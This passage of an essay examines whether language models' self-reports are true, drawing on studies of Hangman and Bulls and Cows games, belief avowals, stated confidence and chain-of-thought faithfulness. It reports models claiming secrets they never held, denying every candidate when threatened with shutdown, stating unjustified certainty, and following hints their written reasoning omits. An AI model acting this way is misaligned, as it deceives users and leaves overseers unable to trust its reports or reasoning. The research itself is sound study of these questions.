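*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar argument about the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. The paper argues that a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't commit to one, and instead makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones. At any point, many objects may still fit. The paper calls this a "superposition" of objects, which shrinks with every answer.

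Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a test that anyone can run. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the player then presses the button to regenerate the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a completely different object that fits just as well. That couldn't happen if it had thought of an object at the start and was reporting it honestly. In a footnote, they say the problem is easy to fix, for example by having the chatbot record the object in a hidden monologue.

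### Hangman and the fork test

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a theorem and an experiment. The paper defines a "private state interactive task" as one in which the assistant must first privately choose a secret, s, from a set of possibilities. At each turn, the assistant must give the reply that a fixed rule determines from s, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. In Hangman, the reply must state whether the guessed letter is in the word and where.

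According to the theorem by Baldelli and colleagues, an assistant whose replies depend only on the public conversation can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret open until the rules of the game settle it and that every reply fits one fixed secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "magnet", and the user guesses the letter P. The assistant must say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "magnet". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the probability of a yes is also the same, when it would need to be 1 for "planet" and 0 for "magnet". Choosing replies at random doesn't help, because only one reply is correct for each secret.

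To test this, they had a simple program play Hangman against four open models. After four turns they made several copies of the dialogue. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was this or that candidate, using five words, including the revealed one, that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest, without having leaked the word earlier. They ran this fork test 50 times for each model and setup. The percentages of runs that passed were:

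| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Its earlier reasoning as well | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes that it rewrote each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Four commercial-style memory systems, which store and look up parts of the conversation, scored between 0% and 14%. They had nothing useful to look up because the word never appeared in the conversation.

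Baldelli and colleagues also had the models play a patient with a hidden illness while a trainee doctor asked about symptoms. When the models had only the public conversation, they passed in 2% to 26% of runs. Keeping their earlier reasoning as well raised this to between 54% and 82% for three of the models, but only to 16% for Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness.

In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words, whereas the smaller GPT-OSS 20B typically denied all of them. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) interprets denying every candidate as lying. In its own fork test on twenty questions, no model did this in ordinary games, but when the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B did it in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%. These models had to write down the selected object in every reply, so they had a recorded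 choice to deny, which a plain Hangman host doesn't have.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested three commercial chatbots in November 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote that it was thinking of a word, drew five blanks and said that the word had no A. The researchers then asked it to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere. It replied that it wasn't, and that its earlier claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state". This retraction is probably right, but it is only another self-report. The researchers had also strongly led the model to it by asking it to admit that it didn't have the word if it couldn't see it. Better evidence is that GPT-5.1 produced no written reasoning in that game, so it had nowhere to store a word.

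Gemini 3 was different because it showed a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn, it settled on "GALAXY" and told the user that it had a word in mind. When the user asked about the letter A, the word in its new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and it answered no. The first report was accurate when Gemini made it, but a Hangman player needs it to stay accurate for the rest of the game.

### A host that always picks the same word

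The proof compares two cases that share a conversation but have different secrets, and a host may never face the second case. For example, a model could answer every guess in every game as if the word were "planet". Its replies would all fit one fixed secret, and other words would also fit the conversation until late in the game. It would therefore meet both of Baldelli and colleagues' conditions, as they define them, without any memory. The theorem applies only if the secret can vary between games with the same public conversation. That is a reasonable meaning of "choose", but it is an extra assumption.

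Real models tend to favour particular words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret, GPT-OSS 120B most often answered "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often answered "python". They note that without random sampling, a model would pick the same secret every time it saw the same prompt.

Even with the randomness removed, a model can name different secrets during a game, because each new question changes the transcript. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0 for most of their models and asked after each turn, in a separate copy of the dialogue, which target the model had selected. In the number-guessing version, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in every dialogue, and on average at 43% of turns. Luo and colleagues describe this as a shift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov objects that there may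 have been no belief to shift, since the model may have produced a new answer each time. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the answers almost stopped changing once the secret was in the text.

A model's habit of favoring one number can also look like memory of a chosen number. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate conversations, "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. If a model has settled on one number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models the total was at or near 0, because they nearly always answered no. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085. At a low temperature it answered yes to 7 about 90% of the time, to 6 about 9% of the time, and almost never to anything else.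 But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, which means that it was answering yes to more than one number, and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Its near-correct total for 1 to 10 therefore came from a habit of answering yes to 7, not from remembering a number it had chosen.

Suppose, though, that a model really did stick to "planet" every time. Whether "I'm thinking of a secret word" would then be true depends on what happens inside the model when it writes the sentence. If its activations represent "planet" at that moment, and do so again whenever it works out a reply, then its answers depend on a particular word and the report seems true. It doesn't matter that the model always uses the same word, just as a man who plays "rhubarb" in every game of Hangman still has that word in mind.

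Jahrens and Martinetz would disagree, because they count something as a thought only if the visible input doesn't determine it. They want to exclude reflexes and biases, but this condition also excludes some thoughts. Someone who silently multiplies 17 by 24 has 408 in mind, even though the question determined the answer.

Alternatively, nothing in the model may correspond to "planet" until the user asks for the word, even though the model would then reliably produce it. In that case, the report is false. Similarly, suppose a woman always says "seven" when asked for a number. If she says she has a number in mind when she hasn't yet thought of one, she is wrong, even if her friends know she will say "seven".

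Both kinds of model would pass the fork test, so telling them apart requires looking at their activations. Researchers have done this with "Taboo" models, which developers train to give hints about one secret word without saying it. This training does put a secret in the weights. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a search for the word in 21 such models, using only the activations at the formatting tokens that open each reply. In 17 of them, the word was among the top four candidates for some group of activations that appeared only after the training. In one model studied in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the secret word was easier to find in the activations while the model was reading the user's question than while it was writing its reply.

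So a Taboo model that says it has a word in mind may well be right, though it would be wrong to say it picked the word, since its developers did that. But the evidence that it has a word in mind comes from its activations rather than its statement. Before the special training, the same model could have written the same sentence with no such word inside it.

### Five games of Bulls and Cows

A Hangman host is hard to catch in a contradiction because there are so many words. Kocakir and Ugurdag chose a game in which they could check every possibility. In Bulls and Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the player guesses. A score of +2 −1 means that two digits are in the right place and one more is in the number but in a different place. If the number is 12345, then 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2. The first digit can't be 0, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6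 = 27,216 possible numbers. After each reply, a computer can list every number that still fits.

A laptop played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026, reading its guesses aloud. It chose each guess at random from the numbers that still fitted all of ChatGPT's replies, so any guess could have been right.

In game 4, ChatGPT's first six replies cut the 27,216 possible numbers to 6,864, then 810, 167, 20, 2 and finally one, 73685. The laptop then guessed 73685. If ChatGPT had picked a number and scored the guesses correctly, that number had to be 73685 and the score had to be +5. ChatGPT replied +2, which left no five-digit number that fitted all its answers. When asked for its number at the end, it gave 34785. That contradicts five of its seven replies, including the last, because 73685 scores +2 −2 against 34785.

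The other games went much the same way:

| Game | First impossible reply | Numbers left just before it | Number named at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of 8 replies |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | None: ChatGPT said it had forgotten |

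ChatGPT claimed at the start of every game that it had picked a number. Until its first impossible reply, its answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would have. In game 5 it gave the score +1 −3 five times in a row, which suggests it was repeating itself rather than comparing digits.

This small study used one account, one language and one day of play. A person typed in ChatGPT's spoken scores by hand, but anyone can check them against the public transcripts. Language models are also bad at this kind of scoring, so ChatGPT could have picked a real number and contradicted itself by miscounting. Miscounting would have to be very common to explain game 1, in which the number ChatGPT named fits none of its eight replies. The argument about storage makes it more likely that there was no number, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its voice mode keeps any hidden reasoning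 between turns. The games are strong evidence that ChatGPT's claims were unreliable, and somewhat weaker evidence about why.

### When every answer fits

A better model might never contradict itself, but that wouldn't show that it had picked a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that plays perfectly without a secret number. For each guess, it randomly picks a number that fits its earlier replies, scores the guess against it, and then discards it. Its replies never contradict each other, because at least one number always fits them all.

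Now compare an honest host that picked its number at random before the game. From the player's point of view, each remaining number is equally likely to be the secret one. So for either host,

P(reply) = (remaining numbers that would give that reply) / (all remaining numbers)

With two numbers left and a guess at one of them, for example, both hosts say +5 half the time. Since the probabilities match at every turn, every possible game is equally likely with either host. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, players needed 5.92 guesses on average against each. However many games someone plays against one host, the results will never reveal which host it is. Yet "I've picked a number" is true for only one of them.

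She could tell the two hosts apart by rewinding the game, since the honest host would repeat its reply and the other might not, but a person on a voice call can't rewind. She may also want protection from a third kind of host, which always gives the reply that leaves the most possibilities open. This host never contradicts itself either, and it made the simulated games 41% longer.

The solution is for the host to commit itself before the first guess. Cryptographers do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, a sort of fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but finding a text that matches a given fingerprint is practically impossible, and so is finding two texts that share one. The host draws a number s and a long random string ρ, and publishes

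h = SHA256(ρ ‖ s)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The random string is necessary because otherwise the player could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 numbers in an instant and see which one matched. At the end the host reveals ρ and s. The player computes the fingerprint herself, and if it matches h, the host must have fixed the number before she began. She can then check all the scores too.

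During the Hangman test, Gemini 3 offered to do something like this after admitting that it hadn't stuck to a word. A model that made up a plausible-looking fingerprint would fail the check at the end, so Kocakir and Ugurdag leave the work to ordinary software. A server draws the number, stores it, publishes the fingerprint and scores each guess, and the model only reports the results. If no such tool is available, they think an assistant should say before the game starts that it can't keep a secret.

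In this design, the model says "I have locked a number", and the player can use the fingerprint to verify that a number was locked. But the model can't see the number until the game is over, so if it said "I'm thinking of a number" instead, that would be false even though the fingerprint would still match.

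## When a model says what it believes

A model can't keep a secret Hangman word in its weights, because training fixed them before the game began. But a model that believes Paris is in France presumably believes it in every conversation, so the weights are a natural place for that belief. "I believe that Paris is in France" could therefore report something that exists apart from the sentence. Boghossian thought such a sentence couldn't also make itself true, because nobody acquires a belief merely by attributing it to herself. Two accounts of self-knowledge give "I believe" a bigger role than he did.

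### Answering by looking at the world

Suppose someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that she will think about armies and alliances, just as she would if asked whether there will be a war, rather than look inward. Philosophers call the question about her belief "transparent" to the question about the world. Once she has concluded that war is coming, she only has to put "I believe that" in front of her conclusion to report her belief.

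If judging that something is true is enough for believing it, this procedure never gives a false result. But the guarantee comes from her judgment about the war, not her judgment about herself. If she instead concluded "I believe that there will be a war" from noticing that she has filled her cellar with tinned food, she might be wrong. Borgoni (2018), in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, argues that the procedure can't generate judgments of the "I am now thinking" kind.

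A language model could easily follow the procedure, because the computation that answers "Is Paris in France?" can also answer "Do you believe that Paris is in France?" The model's belief reports would then agree with its other assertions, but the reports would be true only if those assertions expressed beliefs.

Older models seem to have used the procedure even on questions about the user's beliefs, where it doesn't apply. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen models prompts of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where "I" is the user. The correct answer is always yes, but when p was false, the models gave it only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the believer was a third person such as James. In one example, the user said they believed that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine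 whether the user believed this, apparently because it had considered whether the claim about knuckles was true.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran took Evans's idea further, arguing that a woman who says "I believe the ice will hold" is making up her mind rather than describing it, and that she takes responsibility for the answer. Commitment accounts like his treat her sincere statement as part of what makes the belief hers.

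But a belief has effects outside the conversation. Someone who believes that the ice will hold will walk on it, let her children skate on it, and be surprised if it cracks. If she says she believes it but stays on the bank, her friends may doubt that she does, even if she spoke sincerely. Saying it may make her more likely to step out, so the statement can be self-fulfilling, but it can't guarantee what she does later.

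A model's avowal has a more limited effect, because it doesn't carry over to new conversations. Even within a conversation, its influence can be weak. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then inserted a false claim into its reply that the figure would have believed, for example that an invisible "aether" carries light, and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim 14% of the time. When they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, it reasoned from the claim 35% of the time. The researchers wrote the claims and chose false ones, so the model had good reason to back down. It might stick more firmly to a claim it had generated itself.

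The word "believe" causes a further problem. Critics of Burge have pointed out that his argument explains how a person knows what she has in mind, but not how she knows that she believes it rather than doubts it. Suppose that after "I", a model gives "believe" a probability of 60%, "suspect" 25% and "doubt" 5%, and that it would follow any of them with "that the ice will hold". All three sentences contain the same thought about the ice, but they can't all describe the model's attitude correctly. The program can therefore draw a verb that makes the report false, whereas any number it drew in "I am thinking of the number 36" would have made that report true.

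### The judgment that defeats itself

Moore's paradox is the mirror image of self-verification. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true of anyone who hasn't looked outside, yet nobody can sensibly say it. Barnett gives the usual explanation, which goes as follows if B(p) means "she believes that p":

1. A woman judges p ∧ ¬B(p). Judging guarantees believing, so she believes the whole conjunction.
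2. Believing a conjunction guarantees believing each half, so she believes p.
3. The second half, ¬B(p), is therefore false, and so is the conjunction.

Barnett discusses Stubborn Stella, who has conclusive evidence that it will rain and can tell by introspection that she is refusing to believe it. Her evidence supports both halves of "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will". But she can't affirm the whole sentence without believing that it will rain, which makes the sentence false.

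By the same reasoning, anyone who judges a modified version of Moore's sentence, "It is raining, and I believe that it is", must be right about the second half, because judging that it is raining gives her the belief. But if she judges only "I believe that it is raining", nothing guarantees that she has judged that it is raining.

All of this assumes that judging something to be true involves believing it. Suppose a chatbot with no beliefs writes, "Paris is in France, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves of the sentence are true. Chatbots sometimes write something close to this when they answer a factual question and add that, as an AI, they don't hold beliefs. So whether Moore's sentence defeats itself when a model writes it depends on whether the model has beliefs.

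In their October 2026 experiments with the speaker called Robin, Zheng and colleagues gave each of 200 statements three endings: "but that's okay", "but it isn't", and "but I don't believe that". Overall, the twelve models (eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5) accepted Moore's ending, "but I don't believe that", less often than the harmless "but that's okay" and more often than the contradictory "but it isn't". People rank the three endings in the same order.

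Rewording the sentence or inserting other material between its halves didn't make it more acceptable to any model family, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. They were tolerant when Robin was reading from a worksheet, but not when she said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom without reading it. With reasoning switched on, acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points.

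The models gave conflicting answers about one case. Robin's evidence shows that p is true, but she believes that it is false, like someone who has read a glass walkway's safety report and still expects to fall through. Nearly all the models answered that she would say p is false, and most ruled out her saying Moore's sentence. They seem to predict that people will assert what they believe, even against the evidence. Yet when asked who might say Moore's sentence, many of the same models picked someone in exactly Robin's situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common in every model family. These results don't show that the models have beliefs of their own to assert.

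### What would count as a belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Beliefs are also correct or incorrect depending on whether they are true. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective.

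On one view, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token, so a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it helped the model predict well. Later training can change that if people reward the model for being truthful. But people can only reward what they take to be true, so the model might learn a standard closer to "what raters accept".

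In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look instead for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, which most theories of belief require. They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

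*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that researchers should apply before they call an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. If a model writes "I believe that umbrellas keep people dry", and researchers find a pattern in its activations that might be the belief, they can assess the pattern against these conditions.

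The first condition is accuracy. The pattern should mark plain truths as true and plain falsehoods as false. If it is just as strong for plain falsehoods as for plain truths, it isn't tracking truth, regardless of what the model writes.

It should also be coherent, so that "people stay dry under umbrellas" gets nearly the same reading as the original and "umbrellas do not keep people dry" gets the opposite reading. This is hard to achieve. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

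Uniformity requires the same pattern to work across subjects. A model would fail this condition if it marked truths about household objects in one way and truths about cities in another. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as partly practical, because such a model might still keep track of the truth, but too inconsistently across subjects for researchers to find its beliefs in new areas.

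The last condition is that the model uses the pattern. Suppose the model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and researchers then push the pattern towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper, the pattern was guiding its advice. If it still recommends the umbrella, something else was guiding the advice, even though the pattern is accurate, coherent and uniform.

The model could write the same avowal in each of the four failures. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

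### Comparing statements with activations

Sturgeon and colleagues also used probes to test whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. They scored statements on a scale where false ones averaged 0 and true ones 1. After training, Llama identified itself as the historical figure 98% of the time, but the scores of false claims the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. A model that says "I believe in the aether" as Darwin may therefore still represent the aether's existence as false.

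Two other kinds of training raised the probe scores more. Training a model on a written description of a character and on self-descriptions in the character's voice raised them by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The other kind produces "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. It raised the scores of some false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28, but the model defended its false claims less often, 56% of the time. So how often a model defends a claim doesn't always match how strongly it represents the claim as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

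*Believe It or Not* (2025) reached a similar result with implanted facts. It tested whether a model applied a new fact widely, held on to it under pressure and represented it like other truths. Telling the model the fact in a prompt produced only shallow changes, but the model did well on all three tests after training on invented documents that took the fact for granted.

Models can also assert falsehoods without playing a role. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined questions designed around popular misconceptions. Measures based on the model's output separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.44 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. These higher scores don't establish that the model knew the right answers, because researchers trained the probes on correct answers, and the probes may have detected information that the model never uses.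 In that case, the detected state fails Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition, and the misconception is the better candidate for the model's belief. On most ordinary factual questions, the output measures did about as well as the probes.

Sometimes a model's answers differ from its internal evidence only because the cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered yes to every question in a test, which made it look ignorant. But the model favoured "yes" more strongly when yes was correct. Moving the cut-off, without changing anything inside the model, brought it to 81% correct.

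### "I am 80% sure"

People often want a model to say how confident it is, and a number looks more informative than "I believe". The usual test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says "I am 80% sure" each time, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, even if it got all 50 easy questions right and only 30 of the 50 hard ones. In that case, 80% was too low for every easy question and too high for the hard ones as a group. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always stating its overall accuracy, which gives the user no information about any particular answer.

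Real models often miss even this target. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model gave a 93% chance came true 70% of the time, and those it gave a 75% chance came true 44% of the time. A probe of the same model's activations was better calibrated.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. "I am 80% sure" also seems to report something about the speaker, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for the match between stated and internal confidence. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. If its internal confidence is 80% and it says so, it is faithfully calibrated even if it is right only half the time.

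### Do the numbers add up?

If a model's stated confidences were degrees of belief in the sense used in probability theory, they would obey the rules of probability. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested two of these rules on claims whose truth is unsettled. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a specific claim shouldn't be more probable than a more general claim it implies.

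Seven models from 2024 or earlier did badly. On average, the probabilities they gave a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 72% of pairs. For GPT-4o, one of the best, the figure was 59%. The models rated a more specific version of a claim as less likely than the original only 58% of the time. This figure slightly understates their consistency, because Freedman and Toni counted equal ratings as failures.

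Newer models still break the rules, though some do so only slightly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models about the next day's share prices, with each question in a separate session. In one especially bad case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, 38.33% of a small rise, and 81.67% of one or the other. A trader could sell the model a $1 bet on "one or the other" for 81.67 cents and buy $1 bets on the two separate outcomes from it for a total of 78.33 cents. Whatever happened, the payouts would cancel and the trader would keep 3.34 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

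The average profit that a trader could guarantee ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could multiply the profit by ten. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. They add that coherence is a property of the model's responses, which may not reveal its beliefs.

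A model's beliefs can also seem more coherent than they are. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with the second step alone, supplying the answer to the first. The second step alone can't be harder, so confidence in it shouldn't be lower. A Qwen model's stated confidence broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. When the researchers instead measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed, the model broke the rule 31% of the time. Either the model's beliefs are incoherent, or agreement between its answers isn't a good measure of them.

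### What a stated confidence tracks

Besides the confidence a language model states, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer might also count as its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence predicted which answers the model would choose to give the user better than it predicted which were right.

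In one model, Gemma 4, Kumaran shifted the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence, and this changed how often the model later stood by its answers. Stated confidence therefore shares an internal cause with what the model does, and it resembles one of Moran's avowals more than a measurement of accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cautions that which of the two signals is better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

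The wording of the request also affects how often a model overstates its certainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

A model may not have a single confidence to report. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four measures through the same conversations. When a user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its accuracy stayed flat and its stated confidence fell, while the probability of its answer often rose. A probe trained to recognise correct answers gave higher readings both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The model's verdict on whether its own answer was true barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the four can't all measure one belief.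 The probe result held up on new questions only for this model, but the other measures disagree even without it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities are each partial readings of a richer internal state.

Writing "I am 80% sure" doesn't make it true, whatever the sentence reports. If it reports the model's accuracy, its truth depends on how well the model does on other questions. If it reports the model's readiness to stand by the answer, its truth depends on what the model does when someone objects. If it reports an internal degree of confidence, the model can get that wrong, because the same activations could produce "80%" in one run and "95%" in the next, and at most one of them can be right.

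A model can, however, make "My forecast is 80%" true by writing it, because its forecast is whatever number it gives. Similarly, a bookmaker sets his odds by announcing them, but people can't tell from the announcement how confident he feels.

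## When a model reasons in writing before it answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which positive whole numbers n make 2ⁿ greater than n². Before answering, the model writes a chain of thought that includes the line "I am now considering the case n = 3." It works out that 2³ is 8 and 3² is 9, so 3 fails. A few cases later, it answers that 2ⁿ is greater for every number except 2, 3 and 4.

The model makes the line about n = 3 true by writing it, as with the report about the number 36. If "considering" means working through the case and not just having it in mind, anyone can check whether the line is true by reading the next few words.

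But someone who reads the chain of thought to learn how the model got its answer assumes two more things, which models seldom state. The first is "this step is part of how I reach the answer", which is true only if the later text depends on the step. The puzzle may have appeared so often in training that the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote about 3. The second is "this is all of my reasoning", which, like "I am thinking only of 36", is a claim about everything else in the model.

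Writing the step doesn't guarantee that it contributes to the answer or that nothing is missing. When the model writes the line about n = 3, there is no answer yet that the line could have contributed to. The claim that it contributes is at best self-fulfilling, because the line becomes part of the transcript and can influence every later token. The claim that nothing is missing isn't even self-fulfilling, because making it doesn't supply whatever is missing.

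Researchers often make both assumptions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect what the model computed. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Working or write-up

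A chain of thought can be part of how a model reaches its answer, or it can accompany an answer the model reached another way. A woman who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper may write down 340 and 68 and then add them to get 408. Her working is part of the calculation, and if she smudged the 68 she might get the wrong answer. A pupil who has copied 408 from his neighbour may write down the same working because the teacher wants to see some.

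The design of language models gives some reason to expect their written reasoning on hard problems to show real working. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result computed in a late layer can't return to the earlier layers unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous one therefore has to pass through the text eventually, though a short one doesn't. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on difficult tasks the chain of thought is the computation itself rather than a description of it.

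Even when a model needs to write something before it answers, the text may not need to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing strings of dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The extra tokens seem to have let the models do more computation. So better performance with a chain of thought doesn't show that the model used the content of that reasoning.

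### Two routes to the answer

When a model writes its answer, it can read both the original question and its chain of thought, so information from the question can reach the answer directly or through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the question P (for "prompt"), the chain of thought C and the answer A. Reasoning is faithful if everything in the question that matters to the answer passes through the chain of thought (P → C → A), and unfaithful if some of it goes directly from P to A.

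They require three things of a faithful chain of thought. It must be sufficient, which means that someone who reads it can tell what the answer will be. It must be complete, so that once she has read it, the question tells her nothing more about the answer. And it must be necessary, so that changing it would change the answer. In symbols, the first two are

H(A | C) is low

I(P ; A | C) ≈ 0

where H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain of thought, and I(P ; A | C) is how much of that uncertainty the question would remove.

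Suppose a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Its chain of thought always ends "the perimeter is 30 cm". Half its users want the answer in centimetres and half in millimetres, and it answers 30 or 300 accordingly, without writing down the conversion. To someone who sees only the chain of thought, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A | C) is one bit. Reading the question would settle which one the model gave, so I(P ; A | C) is also one bit. This shortcut is harmless, but models can also follow a hint in the question without mentioning it, and that would show up in I(P ; A | C) too.

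The pupil who copied 408 passes the tests of sufficiency and completeness, because his working leads to 408 and the question adds nothing to it. He fails only the test of necessity, which requires someone to change his working and see whether his answer changes too.

It is hard to measure whether a chain of thought is necessary to a model's answer. Jia and colleagues compared two models, one of which admitted following hints much more often than the other (89.4% of the time against 54.3%). One measure, which recorded how far the probabilities of a model's answers moved when the chain of thought was hidden from it, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Another, which tested how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in the chain of thought, ranked them correctly. Jia and colleagues also tried to make models more faithful, for instance by preventing the answer from drawing directly on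 the question during training updates. Afterwards, the models' written reasoning revealed more of the shortcuts they took.

### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer. If you could replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. Suppose the question about the triangle included the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copied it and answered 32. Its steps about Pythagoras might be correct, but they wouldn't be why it answered 32.

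A chain of thought is complete only if it includes every critical cause of the answer, though it can omit some details of the computation. It is sound only if its steps follow the rules of good reasoning.

"This step is part of how I reach the answer" is true only if the chain of thought meets the conditions of causal relevance and causal dependence, and "this is all of my reasoning" requires completeness. "I am now considering the case n = 3" could be true even in a chain of thought that met none of the four conditions.

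Soundness fits awkwardly among the four requirements. Barez and colleagues describe the four as jointly necessary, yet they acknowledge that a model can reason badly, in which case a faithful account of its reasoning would be unsound. The acknowledgement seems right for self-reports. If a model really does add 5, 12 and 13 and get 31, then writing "5 + 12 + 13 = 31" truthfully reports a mistake.

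An unsound chain of thought is more suspicious when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then writes that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13", and gets the correct perimeter. Something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, particularly on the harder ones, even though nothing in the experiment pressured the models to disguise their reasoning.

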